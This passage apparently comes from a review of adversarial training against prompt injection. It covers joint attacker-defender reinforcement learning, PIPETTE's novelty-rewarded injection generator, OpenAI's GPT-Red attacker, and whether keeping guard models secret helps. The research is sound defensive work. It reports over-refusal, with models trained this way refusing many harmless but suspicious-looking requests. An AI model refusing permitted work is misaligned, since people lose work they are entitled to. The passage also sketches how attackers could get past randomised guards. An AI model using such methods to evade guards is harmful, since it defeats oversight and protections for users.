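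Later methods differ in what the attacker and defender share. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one set of parameters and rewards it for both attack and defence. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains its attacker against other defending models as well as its own opponent, and penalises repetitive attacks.

Joint training can also make a model refuse too much. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless requests phrased to look suspicious fell from 98.8% to 69.9% with AdvGame and to 72.8% with Paulus and colleagues' version of Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues report a much smaller drop for their own version, to 93.6%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the details of training.

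### Hardening agents against generated injections

An attacker that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily produce better material for training a defender. He et al. compared two existing methods for generating injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained a defender on each method's attacks and tested it against three unseen attacks. With one training method, the strongest unseen attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons.

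The likely reason is repetition. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, it can collect rewards by rewording the same idea. He and colleagues' method, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, and the system builds a dictionary of the strategies it has seen. It then rates how well the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 to 1:

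$$\text{novelty reward} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack scores 0.1 if the dictionary explains it at 0.9, however unusual its wording, and 0.8 if the dictionary explains it at 0.2.

PIPETTE then trains the agent to ignore injections without abandoning the user's task. Because the developers planted the injections, they know exactly which text is hostile. For each token the agent writes, they compare how likely the agent would be to write it if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it:

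$$\text{token reward} = \log\frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

This gives the agent more guidance than a single reward for the whole task, which doesn't show where the agent went wrong. The agent also learns to check, before each action, whether the last tool result contained an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request.

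He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using an evolutionary search that made up to 248 attempts at each.

| Agent's model | Success with no added defence | Success against an earlier training method | Success against PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

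Without an attack, the PIPETTE agents completed nearly as many tasks as the originals, or slightly more. On these three models, that is a better balance than many guards achieve. The evidence is limited because a single combination changes a result by 2.5 percentage points and a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their searches used standard instructions and got information about PIPETTE only from the agent's behaviour.

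PIPETTE may also leave a blind spot shared across the model family, because its attacker starts as a copy of the model it will harden. On a separate set of attacks, its dictionary reached an average explanation score of about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama, compared with about 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE therefore covered far more strategies than RL-Hammer, but not all of them. It also runs the attacker only once, against the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduces.

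OpenAI used the same general approach on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against many defending models that were learning at the same time. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against a more varied group encouraged it to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, an amount few other developers could afford.

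OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On one hard category of injection in users' messages, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In an exercise on unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. Resistance was lower on other attacks and domains kept out of training, ranging from just over 50% to 89%.

The exercise also tested GPT-5.6 against the attacker that had helped train it, and both models came from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection written by people, but that collection was a fixed set from 2025. A model from another company, trained to attack GPT-5.6, would give better evidence of weaknesses that OpenAI's models miss.

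### Keeping the defence secret or changing it

An attacker who doesn't know which models a company uses has to guess which surrogate to practise on. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much this uncertainty helps the defender, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some of them trained to resist small changes to images. The attacker chose a resistant or an ordinary surrogate for developing the attack, and the defender chose which kind of classifier to deploy.

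Attacks generally worked better when the two choices matched. For one attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the classifier's error rates were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary classifier deployed | Resistant classifier deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Resistant | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that it uses a resistant classifier, the attacker picks a resistant surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, its best strategy is to choose at random and deploy the ordinary classifier 21.53% of the time. Both surrogates then work equally well for the attacker, and the error rate is

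$$0.2153 \times 34.84\% + 0.7847 \times 36.41\% \approx 36.07\%$$

Secrecy therefore helps the defender by only about a third of a percentage point. Announcing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, announcing the choice hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not hurt the defender on the other collection.

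Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict is small in their results, mainly because an attacker can guess that the defender uses the resistant classifier, which is usually the better choice. Secrecy might help more if a company had several equally good guards with different weaknesses. The researchers suggest that mixing other kinds of defence could help more, but they did not test this. Their percentages may not apply to language models.

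In an example with invented numbers, a company has two guards, A and B. An attack built for one guard gets past it 40% of the time and past the other 10% of the time. If the company uses only A and attackers know this, their attacks succeed 40% of the time. If the system picks a guard at random for each request, an attack built for A succeeds (40% + 10%)/2 = 25% of the time. Running both guards on every request would let through at most 10% of these attacks, but would require more computation and cause more false alarms.

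Choosing between two guards at random works poorly if the attacker can keep trying. If one text always gets past guard A, an attacker who sends it five times has about a 97% chance of reaching A at least once. Assigning each account one guard for a period would prevent this, although an attacker could then use the account to study that guard. A planted email sent to many inboxes would still reach A in about half of them. The attacker could also search for text that fools both guards, which is easier if the guards' training data overlaps.

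Security engineers have long accepted Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a guard's weaknesses remain until the company retrains or replaces the guard. Secrets also leak through a system's behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues' decoys identified attackers' models from a few work notes, and attackers could try something similar on a defender agent whose text they can read.

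As in any adaptive test, the testers should therefore know how the defence works, including how it chooses between models. If the system passes, the company can still keep the exact models and thresholds private so that attackers need more tries. It should also have a replacement guard ready, tested for both misses and false alarms, in case an attack on the current one becomes public.
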